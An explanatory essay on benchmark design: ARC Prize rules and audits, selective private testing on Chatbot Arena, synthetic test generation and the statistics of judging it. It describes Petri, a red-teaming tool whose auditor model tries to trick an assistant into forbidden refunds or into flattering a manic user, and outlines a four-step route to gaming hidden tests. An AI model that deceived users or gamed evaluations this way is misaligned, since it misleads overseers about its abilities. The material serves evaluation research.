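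*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks at $0.20 a task. When ARC Prize (2025) announced the winners, the best verified commercial model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a task on its own and 54% at about $30 a task with Poetiq's harness.

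We can't tell from these figures how much the open-source and offline rules lowered competitors' scores. Opus 4.5 cost 11 times as much per task as NVARC's system, and Poetiq's system cost about 150 times as much. The scores also come from different tasks, because commercial models are never tested on the private set. ARC Prize could separate the effect of access from that of money by running the best open entries on the semi-private tasks with a budget of $2.20 a task and measuring how much of the gap remained.

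The cost per task depends on which tasks ARC Prize counts. Case and Danger mention in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a Kaggle entry works through 240 tasks, semi-private and private together. A $50 budget comes to $0.42 a task for 120 tasks but $0.21 for 240. At $0.20 a task, NVARC may therefore have used nearly its whole budget rather than only half. The 2025 rules also give a figure of about $2.50 a task for the Grand Prize, which is hard to reconcile with either $0.42 or $0.21.

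Commercial models have since come close to solving ARC-AGI-2. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, puts GPT-5.6 Sol above 90% on both older benchmarks. No entry reached the competition's 85% target in 2025, so ARC Prize continued the contest in 2026. Case and Danger report 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard for their combination with NVARC's system. This is not an official final result; ARC Prize plans to announce those on December 4, 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* lists an official score of 16.53 under the offline limits, far below Astra's scores with either harness.

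The commercial scores are therefore the better guide to what AI can do with these puzzles. The competition shows what a small team can do cheaply, on its own hardware, with a method that others can study. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company would find an equivalent ranking of offline systems more useful, even if every system on it trailed the commercial leaders.

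### Rules on training data

ARC Prize doesn't limit how much compute or money entrants use to train a model beforehand, and one entrant, NVARC, relied heavily on synthetic training puzzles. The competition can show which system solves the most tasks under its limits, but not which method learns the most from a given amount of data. A contest that compares learning methods also has to control the training data.

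BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, limits training data by word count. In the 2025 round, the Strict track allowed 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million, and a model could go through its data at most ten times. Without the limit on repetition, a team with more hardware could have gained an advantage by training on the same words hundreds of times. Entrants could choose their own texts, so selecting good data was part of the contest. A separate Interaction track let a model learn from a larger teacher model, which would have been a way around the word limit in the other tracks.

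WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, has traditionally limited the sources of training data rather than the amount. Entrants in its constrained track trained only on data listed by the organisers, while unconstrained entrants could use anything, including private collections of translated documents. If one constrained system beat another, its method was the likely explanation, whereas an unconstrained system might have won because it had better documents.

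Large pretrained models make this distinction harder to maintain. Few teams still build translation systems from scratch, so WMT's organisers began to allow certain named models in the constrained track. The comparison remains fair in that all entrants can use the same models. But nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows exactly which translations were in the training data, and the data for one of the models may include the test documents.

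Data rules are also the hardest access rules to enforce. An organiser can confirm that weights are downloadable by downloading them, and can enforce an offline rule by disconnecting the machine from the network. But a finished model doesn't come with a reliable record of its training data, so the organiser has to trust the entrant unless the training is small enough to repeat, as it was in the LLM Efficiency Challenge.

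### How organisers check entries

The simplest check is to read the code. ARC Prize audits submissions to the Verified leaderboard for rule breaches, particularly programs that record the tasks or call unknown outside services. Any external code a submission uses must be public. An audit can also reveal stored answers or instructions written for particular tasks, but not answers a model has memorised, because those are spread over billions of parameters that no one can read like a program.

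An audit's usefulness also depends on the rule it enforces. When OpenAI's settings raised its score on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made a distinction that an auditor could apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use.

The organiser can then rerun the entry. Entrants to ARC Prize submit a Kaggle notebook, a document that contains the program and can run it. ARC Prize replaces the notebook's public tasks with semi-private ones and runs it. The program may use computers rented from another company, but it must run without human help. Rerunning exposes invented scores and scores that depended on manual intervention, and the entrant never handles the test tasks. The organiser can't rerun an entry if its package fails to build,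 as happened many times in the LLM Efficiency Challenge.

Rerunning an entry is a weaker check when the entry calls a closed model. ARC Prize requires any outside service to be publicly and commercially available, so that the organizers can open their own account and pay for the run. But if the provider later changes or withdraws the model, the same notebook may give a different score, and nobody can tell whether the original score was genuine.

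Hidden tasks test for memorised answers, which an audit or a rerun on public tasks would not expose. But entrants can still learn about hidden tasks from the scores they receive. In 2025, 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions to ARC Prize's competition, or about ten each. Suppose a team submits ten versions that would each solve 20% of all such tasks. On 120 tasks, the standard error of each score is 3.7 points. If luck affects the ten versions independently, the best will score about 25.6% on average, and the team will believe it has improved. ARC Prize therefore shows semi-private scores during the contest but decides the prizes on the private tasks, which it scores only once, after the deadline.

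Public practice tasks can also be a poor guide to the hidden ones. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who took third place at ARC-AGI-3's first milestone in 2026, found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict his leaderboard position.

A hidden set may still fail if it closely resembles the public one. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could exploit this:

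1. Ask a model to invent more tasks like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and use a program to check the solutions.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat until there are millions of tasks.

The model then never sees a hidden task, but it has trained on so many similar ones that little is new to it. The paper argues that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or by design. As evidence, it cites a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses to display those numbers.

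This is good evidence that the model knew the ARC format, but it doesn't show that anyone had generated practice tasks, since the colour code appears in public files and in many discussions of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much such knowledge raises scores. Whether training on generated tasks counts as gaming depends on the purpose. A school that teaches arithmetic with a million practice sums has still taught arithmetic, and someone who only needs the puzzles solved has no reason to object. But such training is a serious problem for ARC Prize, whose benchmark is supposed to measure how well a system handles tasks it couldn't prepare for.

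The paper's remedy is to make private tasks different from the public ones. This makes public scores less informative and partly explains why ARC Prize accepts a 15-point difference for ARC-AGI-3. Other organisers are also withholding more of their tests. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has rebuilt its main index so that developers can't train on most of the test.

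Checks deter more if failing them has consequences. ARC Prize may remove a result, announce the removal, and ban the entrant from future tests, permanently if necessary. It also publishes the names of its donors, who include companies whose models it tests. By its own policy, donors get no access to unpublished tasks and can't delay a result, and staff with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about that company.

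### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, seems hard to game because real users submit new requests every day, so there is no fixed list of answers to memorise. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then converts the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

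In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies could test many unreleased variants of a model on the site at once, see the ratings, and make only the best one public. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also tested extensively in private. According to the paper, the site had never stated this policy, and many smaller developers didn't know about it.

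Choosing the best of many ratings inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 equally good variants whose ratings vary independently by chance, the highest rating will be about two standard errors too high on average. If each rating had a hypothetical standard error of 10 points, the company would see a false lead of about 20 points on average. In practice the variants differ in quality, so the company also learns which style of answer voters prefer.

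LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, rejected the criticism when the paper appeared. It said that every developer could submit models for testing, and that those that chose to submit fewer were not being treated unfairly. It also said it published scores only for models that developers had released, so a company couldn't simply report the highest score from its private tests.

The reply is partly convincing. The lucky 20 points will disappear if the public rating uses only votes collected after the company has chosen a variant, but some of the luck will remain if earlier votes still count. Even with only new votes, a company with 27 attempts can find out what Arena voters like and release the variant that suits them best, which may not be the one that helps its customers most. Inviting everyone doesn't make the chances equal either, because few developers can afford to build 27 variants.

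Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how much data developers received. Developers receive more requests from real users when their models appear in more comparisons. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest share for a nonprofit developer such as the Allen Institute for AI.

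Singh and colleagues tested whether such data help by training a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data therefore help a model answer Arena-style requests, but the experiment doesn't show how many places a leading company gained on the leaderboard, since such a company already has plenty of conversations from its own products.

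Model removals are another problem. The site had officially retired 47 models, but the paper counts 205 that had stopped appearing in practice, 64% of them open-weight or fully open-source. The rating method assumes that a model's chance of beating a given opponent stays the same. If users start asking harder questions after a model has left, its old rating no longer measures how well it would do against current models.

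Several of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they began the study after Cohere's models appeared less often than they had expected. That is a reason to want independent confirmation of their estimates. But the case against selective disclosure doesn't depend on those estimates, because picking the best result has the same statistical effect regardless of who points it out.

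The paper recommends that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a stated number of variants at a time, such as three. It also recommends that the site treat open and proprietary models equally when removing models, and return to a sampling method that favours comparisons with the most uncertain outcomes. Publishing every score is the most useful of these measures for other benchmarks too, since readers who can see that a company made 27 attempts can allow for it. Organisers who want to let developers test unreleased models in confidence could publish the number of variants immediately and the scores after release. They could then base the public rating only on votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant.

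## Generating synthetic test data

A company with plenty of real requests, and staff who can work out the right answers, has little reason to make up test items. But real requests may be private, and they seldom cover rare or dangerous cases, such as a refund claim after a derailment or an attempt to trick the assistant into paying out thousands of false claims.

Models may also have seen the real items in training. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about Mozart's date of birth. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model deduced the date, looked it up or remembered it. One could change the date in a copy of Wikipedia, but the new date would contradict the article on Beethoven, who might have met Mozart in 1787.

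Real items may have no agreed answer. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), which presents a benchmark for library cataloguing, cites a study of 465,187 works in several library catalogues. The catalogues shared a main subject heading for 93.3% of the works but assigned identical sets of headings to only 39.4%. A benchmark that accepted only one library's headings would mark many reasonable answers wrong.

A test generator, the program or model that makes the items, can invent anything from a few numbers to a whole situation.

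| Type of generator | What it keeps of real data | What it invents | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template or procedural world | the form of a question or document, and general rules such as kinship | people, numbers and facts | a program calculates it |
| Questions on real documents | the documents | the questions | a model works it out from the document |
| Synthetic corpus | the labels, such as library subjects | the documents | the instructions to the model that wrote the document |
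| Simulated scenario | sometimes the product's own instructions and harness | the user, the conversation and the tool results | usually nowhere; another model judges the behaviour |

### Templates and invented worlds

The simplest test generator is a sentence with gaps. The railway company could write "My £[price] train to [town] arrived [number] minutes late. How much do I get back?" and have a program fill the gaps and calculate the refund. If the company pays back half the fare for delays of 30 to 59 minutes, the refund on a £40 ticket for a 45-minute delay is £20. The program can make thousands of messages in seconds, and every answer is right as long as the company has stated its rule correctly.

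Researchers have used templates to check whether models had memorised a test. GSM-Symbolic did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. According to Gong and colleagues, GSM-Symbolic found that the leading models of the time did significantly worse after minor or even meaningless changes to the problems. A drop like this suggests memorisation, provided that the new problems are no harder than the old ones, but some changes, such as replacing £40 with £38.65, also make the arithmetic harder.

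PhantomWiki extends the method to a whole fictional world:

1. The program builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child. It then makes random pairs of people friends.
2. It gives everyone a name, a birth date that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies.
3. It turns each person's facts into a short article made of fixed sentences, such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."
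4. It combines question templates, so that "Who is the friend of David?" can grow into "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?"
5. It translates each question into a query in Prolog, a programming language for logic, which finds every correct answer.

The system under test gets only the articles, which list only close relatives. Finding someone's nephew therefore takes two steps, first finding a sibling and then the sibling's son, while finding a second cousin takes five. The designer can make questions harder by adding steps, and make the search harder by adding people. When the world grew from 50 people to 500, the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 51 to 41 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missing and wrong names. A world of 100,000 people takes about six minutes to generate on eight processor cores.

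These answers are about as certain as a benchmark's answers can be, but the articles are much tidier than real ones, which bury facts in long paragraphs and sometimes contradict each other. Gong and colleagues tried using a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write the articles, but it introduced factual errors, so they went back to fixed sentences.

The PhantomWiki paper also describes the benchmark as resistant to memorisation, but leaves testing this to future work. A new world makes remembered answers useless, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of other PhantomWiki worlds. ARC Prize sees the same weakness in its older puzzles.

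### Questions written from real documents

A company that wants to test an assistant on its own rulebook can have a language model write the questions. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. The tool splits each document into passages and summarises the whole document. A model then uses the summary and one or more passages to write questions, answers and exact quotations that support the answers. Several models do this for the same passages, because each tends to write questions about different things.

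To test models on facts they could not have memorised, Shashidhar and colleagues collected 7,368 documents published after March 1, 2025. Anyone repeating the test with newer models would need to collect newer documents.

In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated 1,854 multiple-choice questions from 84 chapters of five textbooks on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. When they simply asked a model for questions about a chapter, many of the questions had only a superficial connection to it. They therefore had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first construct a solution, in which each step applies a concept from the chapter, and then write a question that the solution answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked the steps.

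For the railway company, the model might start with an £80 ticket and a delay of 75 minutes, which earns a full refund. It would then subtract a £20 voucher the passenger has already received, leaving £60, and only then write the passenger's message. A checker can follow these steps more easily than solve the problem from scratch. The steps also suggest plausible wrong options, such as £80, which someone would get by forgetting to subtract the voucher.

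Islam and colleagues removed the textbooks' exercises so the model wouldn't copy them. They also dropped easy and medium questions, which did little to separate the tested models. The whole set cost about $515 in model fees.

One weakness is that Gemini 3.1 Pro also took the test, and it had the best results of the 12 models in machine learning and corporate finance. It may be the best model in those subjects, or it may have benefited from questions built from its own reasoning, and the results don't show which explanation is right. Organisers can avoid this doubt by using a test generator that isn't being tested, or by comparing the ranking with one based on another model's questions.

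### Documents written to order

Bommarito generates the documents as well. SHELF consists of 62,899 texts written by 25 language models, and its tasks include sorting the texts by subject and finding texts of the same type. For the newer texts, the program first creates a specification that sets the subject, topics, document type, audience, tone, region and length. The subjects and document types come from Library of Congress vocabularies. A language model then writes the text to this specification, which also provides the correct answers.

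The program draws each property independently, whereas properties in real collections are often related. Most sermons are about religion, for example, so a system can guess the subject from the style without understanding the text. SHELF contains professional sermons about networks and biotechnology, for which that guess would be wrong. But independent draws can also produce nonsensical combinations. In the first version, 76.4% of the texts with two regional labels had labels from different regions. Bommarito corrected this in the second version by drawing only compatible labels.

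If each model wrote mostly about certain subjects, a system could also find the right label by recognising which model wrote a text instead of what the text is about. Bommarito prevents this in a subset of 18,345 texts by having 15 models write across the same range of labels. The full corpus is less balanced, and one model wrote 47.7% of it.

A label from a specification describes the text the writing model was told to produce, which may differ from the text it produced. This makes poor scores hard to interpret. When Bommarito tested whether systems could tell if two texts had the same tone, the best one ranked a matching pair above a non-matching pair only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The systems may be unable to detect tone, or the writing models may not have varied it as instructed. Human readers could settle the question by labelling a sample without seeing the specifications.

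### Simulated users and tools

Some behaviour only appears in the course of a conversation. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model, the auditor, to play everyone the system under test deals with. Anthropic describes the basic procedure, which would work like this for the refund assistant:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test, such as "Find out whether the assistant pays a forbidden refund to someone who claims to work for the railway."
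2. The auditor makes a plan, invents a passenger and writes the first message.
3. If the assistant asks to see a booking, the auditor makes up a record and returns it as if it came from the company's database.
4. The conversation continues over several turns. The auditor can also roll it back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

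*Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation for the tool, lists over 170 ready-made seeds. One tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. Researchers can study this behavior without waiting for a real case or putting anyone at risk.

Petri needs no database or real user, so creating a new scenario takes little more than writing a paragraph of instructions. However, the auditor has to keep the details it invents consistent. If it gives a ticket price of £80 in one tool result and £60 in the next, the assistant may fail because of the contradiction. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes that make the simulation more realistic. Dish, a later add-on that Anthropic announced when it handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, runs the test with the model's actual standing instructions and harness, so the test includes more of the real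 product.

Comparing two systems is also harder than with fixed questions. The auditor responds to what each system writes, so the same seed leads to different conversations, and one system may face a more persistent passenger than the other. Running several conversations per seed reduces the effect of luck. Since there is no stored answer, the result also depends on the judge. Researchers should have people score a sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's scores, and publish how often the people and the judge agree.

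### Checking the items

Some generated items can't be solved because they lack necessary information. A model may refer to a table it left out, or write "according to the chapter" in a question for someone who doesn't have the chapter. Islam and colleagues used a model to check questions for missing information and repair them. A model can also fail to produce any item. In SHELF, one writing model used up its output limit on reasoning in 14.6% of calls and returned no text, mostly when asked for a short text.

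Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 trained people review about 2,000 questions that had passed automatic filters. Three people judged each question on whether it was clear and sensible, and whether the passage and quotations were enough to answer it. By majority vote, about 85% passed on all counts. At that rate, a test of 200 questions would contain about 30 bad ones. Of the questions that OpenAI's o3 mini wrote, 96% passed, but they covered a narrow range and were often routine. A designer who picks a generator only for its pass rate may therefore get a less varied and less interesting test.

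**Is the stored answer right?** *YourBench* compares each quotation in an item with the source passage and keeps the item if the average match is above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. An item with four exact quotations and a fifth that matches at 0.4 would average 0.88 and pass. The check also can't show that a quotation supports the answer. For example, an answer about season tickets could quote "Claims must arrive within 28 days" exactly from the rulebook when a different rule applies to season tickets.

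Islam and colleagues had one expert in machine learning and one in finance solve samples of the questions. Each expert also solved a sample of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, because when a strong model's answer differs from the stored one, the stored answer may be wrong. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the random samples.

| Subject | Wrong answers in the random sample | Plausible range for all questions | Wrong answers among questions a top model missed |
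|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0% to 4.5% | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 0% to 15% | 1 of 26 |

Islam and colleagues compare these results with the error rates reported for two human-written benchmarks, 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions. The three samples together had 3 errors in 202 questions, which supports the claim that their method produces fewer errors. The machine-learning sample alone doesn't support it, because its true error rate could be as high as MMLU's. All three errors were in that sample, and each involved a missing or misapplied constant or scaling factor in a theorem that the checking model failed to catch.

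The sample of missed questions can also leave out questions with wrong answers, because the two models that picked it had written and checked the questions. If Gemini repeats a mistake from its written answer when it takes the test, and Claude overlooks the mistake both times, the question counts as solved and no expert sees it. A model from a third company would be better for flagging suspicious answers.

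To find duplicates, both teams converted questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and treated questions as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.9. Islam and colleagues removed 151 questions this way, 104 of them in corporate finance. (Their statistics don't account for 66 of the 2,080 original candidates.) An embedding filter can miss questions that describe different scenarios but need the same calculation, so they also instructed the model to avoid any question that could be solved with the same reasoning as a previous one.

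When Shashidhar and colleagues find a group of similar questions, they keep one and weight it by the group's size. This preserves the emphasis of the original set, but that emphasis reflects the questions language models tend to generate, and passengers may care about other things. A company that knows how common each type of request is should set the weights itself.

Duplicates do more damage if a system is trained on some of them and tested on others. In a SHELF pilot, eight models each wrote one text for each of 600 specifications. When Bommarito divided the texts at random between training and test sets, 598 specifications had texts in both sets. He now keeps all texts from one specification in the same set, but he can't do this for the 42,532 older texts because he didn't store their specifications.

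A synthetic text can give away its answer by containing the name of its subject. Some repetition is normal, since a text about birds ought to contain the word "birds", so a designer needs real texts for comparison. The name of the subject class appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of SHELF's texts, compared with 6.1% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Bommarito deleted each text's label words and, as a control, deleted the same number of random words instead. Without the label words, the average score for identifying the subject fell by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg, while the random deletions made almost no difference. The leak made SHELF somewhat easier but hardly changed the order of the systems.

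The writing models often repeated the names of their topics, partly because the prompts included those names, even though the prompts described the subject and document type in other words. Telling one model not to use the topic words as labels cut the share of texts that repeated them from 82.2% to 4.4%, but in blind comparisons the texts written under this instruction covered their assigned topics 11.7 points less often. Bommarito kept the original prompts, which was reasonable because a text on the wrong topic has a wrong answer, whereas one that names its topic is still a usable item.

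**Would an expert accept it?** Experts can notice problems that automatic checks don't look for, such as a refund question that is solvable and correct but concerns a ticket the railway stopped selling years ago. But their time is expensive. The two experts in Islam and colleagues' study spent 118 hours on 290 questions, about 24 minutes each, which at almost any wage costs far more than the $515 spent on generating the whole set. No cataloguer has reviewed SHELF, so nobody knows how well a person would score on it or whether its remaining errors would matter in a library. A designer with little money should have an expert solve a random sample of 100 items and publish the number of errors found.

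### Counting independent items

Generated items are easy to produce, but adding thousands of them can make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose the railway company makes 1,000 messages from 10 templates, 100 from each, and an assistant answers 70% correctly. If the messages were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. But an assistant that doesn't understand partly used return tickets will fail most of the messages from the template about them, whatever towns and prices they contain, so the company learns almost nothing more after the first few failures.

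The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of items, *m* is the number from each template, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on two items from the same template. *ρ* is 0 if success on one item is unrelated to success on the other, and 1 if the system gets either all or none of each template's items right. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 1,000 messages carry as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20, independent ones. The standard error is then √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 points, and the assistant's true score could plausibly be from 50% to 90%.

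| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Effective sample size | Standard error at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 | 10.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 10.3 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 10.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

With 10 templates and this correlation, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20, however many items the company generates. The company would learn far more by writing 90 new templates than by generating 9,000 more messages from the existing ones.

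This calculation treats the 10 templates as a sample from the many kinds of message that passengers might send. If the company handled exactly 10 kinds of refund and the test had a template for each, in the right proportions, the standard error would be only about 1 point, because no kinds would be missing. The designer therefore has to decide whether the score is meant to describe only these templates or refunds in general, as most benchmark scores are.

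The designer can estimate the standard error without knowing the correlation in advance, by calculating the system's score on each template and dividing the standard deviation of those scores by the square root of the number of templates. In the example, the template scores would have a standard deviation of about 33 points, and 33 / √10 again gives about 10. To compare two systems that answered the same items, the designer subtracts one system's score from the other's on each template and does the same calculation with the differences.

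PhantomWiki has 50 templates with 10 questions each. Gong and colleagues generated three worlds and calculated most of their standard errors from the differences in scores between them. Because all three worlds use the same templates, those errors measure how much a score depends on the particular people and facts in a world, but not how it would change with other types of question.

Items can also depend on each other without sharing a template. Islam and colleagues' questions come from 84 chapters, about 22 per chapter, and a model that misunderstands one chapter may fail several of its questions. In SHELF, a test with 4,000 pairs of texts uses the same text in several pairs, so Bommarito estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of texts and including all the pairs that contain them. The best system on one such test scored 83.1, plus or minus about 2.1 points. A standard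 formula for 4,000 independent pairs would give a margin of about 1.3 points, so the pairs provided roughly as much precision as 1,500 independent ones.

With Petri, conversations that start from the same seed are related in this way. A researcher running 1,000 conversations could use 100 seeds ten times each or 500 seeds twice each. Ten runs per seed show better how reliably a system behaves in one situation, while 500 seeds give a more precise average over many situations.

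## Testing whether synthetic results match real ones

The railway company's assistant worked out 82% of the refunds correctly on synthetic messages and 61% on real ones. The synthetic test therefore overstates this model's accuracy, but results from one model can't show whether the test would lead the company to buy the wrong model. If every model scored about 21 points lower on real messages, the model with the highest synthetic score would still be the best choice for passengers.

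Level agreement is how closely two tests match in the score or failure rate they give the same system. Rank agreement is how closely they match in how they order a group of systems. A buyer choosing among five products mainly needs rank agreement. A regulator needs level agreement to check whether a product fails more than once in 100 uses, because even the best of the five may fail too often.

### Measuring order and level

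Kendall's tau measures rank agreement by comparing every pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both tests put the same system ahead, and discordant if they disagree. If there are no ties:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. In the invented example below, five systems take a real test and two synthetic ones.

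| System | Real test | Synthetic test X | Synthetic test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 85% | 79% |
| B | 66% | 78% | 81% |
| C | 61% | 80% | 75% |
| D | 55% | 72% | 70% |
| E | 48% | 66% | 63% |

Five systems make ten pairs. Test X swaps second and third place, while test Y swaps first and second. Each synthetic test has nine concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8 for both. But only test Y changes the winner. A company that relied on test Y would buy B and get 66% of real cases right instead of 70%. Anyone who uses a synthetic test to pick a winner should report this loss of four percentage points as well as tau.

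Test Y gives the wrong winner even though its scores are slightly closer to the real ones, averaging 13.6 points too high compared with 16.2 for test X. The order depends on whether a test raises all scores by the same amount. If A leads B by four points on real items, a synthetic test reverses them only if it adds over four points more to B's score than to A's. Test Y adds 9 points to A and 15 to B, a difference of six.

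Researchers also use two other measures, which are easy to misread. Spearman's rank correlation penalises larger changes in a system's rank more heavily. It is 0.9 for both synthetic tests in the example, so a Spearman value of 0.9 isn't better than a tau of 0.8. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves but ignores a constant shift. If a synthetic test added 20 points to every score, Pearson's correlation would be 1 even though every score was wrong.

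All these measures are unreliable when comparing only a few systems. Five systems have 120 possible orders, and a random order has a tau of at least 0.8 one time in 24. With four systems, swapping one pair of neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, and a random order does at least that well one time in six.

### Tests that kept the order

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, compared human and synthetic questions about the same texts. They took 100 samples from each of 12 existing question sets and had language models write new questions from the passages. Other models, and some of the same ones, then answered both sets without seeing the passages. When multiple-choice questions from five writing models were pooled, the Spearman correlation between the human and synthetic model rankings was 0.91, and the Pearson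 correlation between the scores was 0.74.

The 0.91 figure is based on each model's average over all 12 question sets, while the 0.74 is based on its scores on each set separately. Averaging cancels out many of the errors in individual sets. A company with a single rulebook would have only one set, so it shouldn't expect 0.91.

The rank correlation also depended heavily on which model wrote the questions and in what format:

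| Question writer | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Five models mixed | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

More capable models didn't always write better tests. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%, which made the models hard to rank. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that long questions are too easy because they contain details that point a model towards the answer.

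A language model had also lightly rewritten the human-written questions in all but one of the sets so that they made sense without their passages, which may have made the two tests more alike. Majurski and Matuszek got almost the same results with three different rewriting models, but a model rewrote the questions each time. They also used free textbooks to rebuild six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The rank correlation there was 0.83, which is more convincing because the textbooks weren't the source of the original questions.

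Bommarito cites this work and tests the claim with SHELF, his library-cataloguing benchmark. His method differs because language models wrote SHELF's documents as well. He ranked 24 embedding models by how well they helped sort texts by subject. He did this on SHELF's synthetic texts, on passages from Project Gutenberg, and on real catalogue records from the LCSHBench benchmark.

| Collections compared | Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
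|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The last row shows how well two real collections agree with each other, which provides a baseline for judging SHELF. SHELF agrees less well with either collection, though the intervals overlap. The average scores are much further apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, 21 of the models averaged 80 on SHELF, 43 on Gutenberg and 52 on LCSHBench. A library could use SHELF to shortlist models, but not to predict how many books they would misfile.

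Before testing three further kinds of task, Bommarito recorded that agreement would require a correlation of at least 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero, on at least three of the four kinds. All four passed against both real collections. The four results aren't independent, because they share the same texts and labels. The models also ranged from quite old to recent, which makes their ranking easier to reproduce. When he left out three weak models, the lowest correlation fell to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93.

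His results also show that stopping after a few models can mislead. The correlation between the rankings from two of SHELF's own tasks was 0.45 after the first nine models and 0.82 after all 24.

### One synthetic test, two answers

Synthetic questions can be good enough to tune one part of a system but not another. A retrieval-augmented system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, then gives them to a language model that writes the answer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested such systems on four datasets. Two were public question sets based on Wikipedia, and two contained questions that people had put to assistants for business software from Pega. Each dataset had 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic ones for each.

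In the first experiment, all systems used the same answer-writing model, but with four different search settings that returned up to one, five or ten passages. The settings mostly ranked similarly on human and synthetic questions. The average tau was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to the reference. This ranking was fairly easy to reproduce because settings that returned more passages usually did better on both types of question.

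Context precision, a measure of whether the search puts the relevant passages first, gave an average tau of only 0.08. The first passage was often enough to answer a synthetic question, while human questions often needed several. A company that tuned its search by this measure might retrieve a single passage to save money and then be unable to answer its customers' questions.

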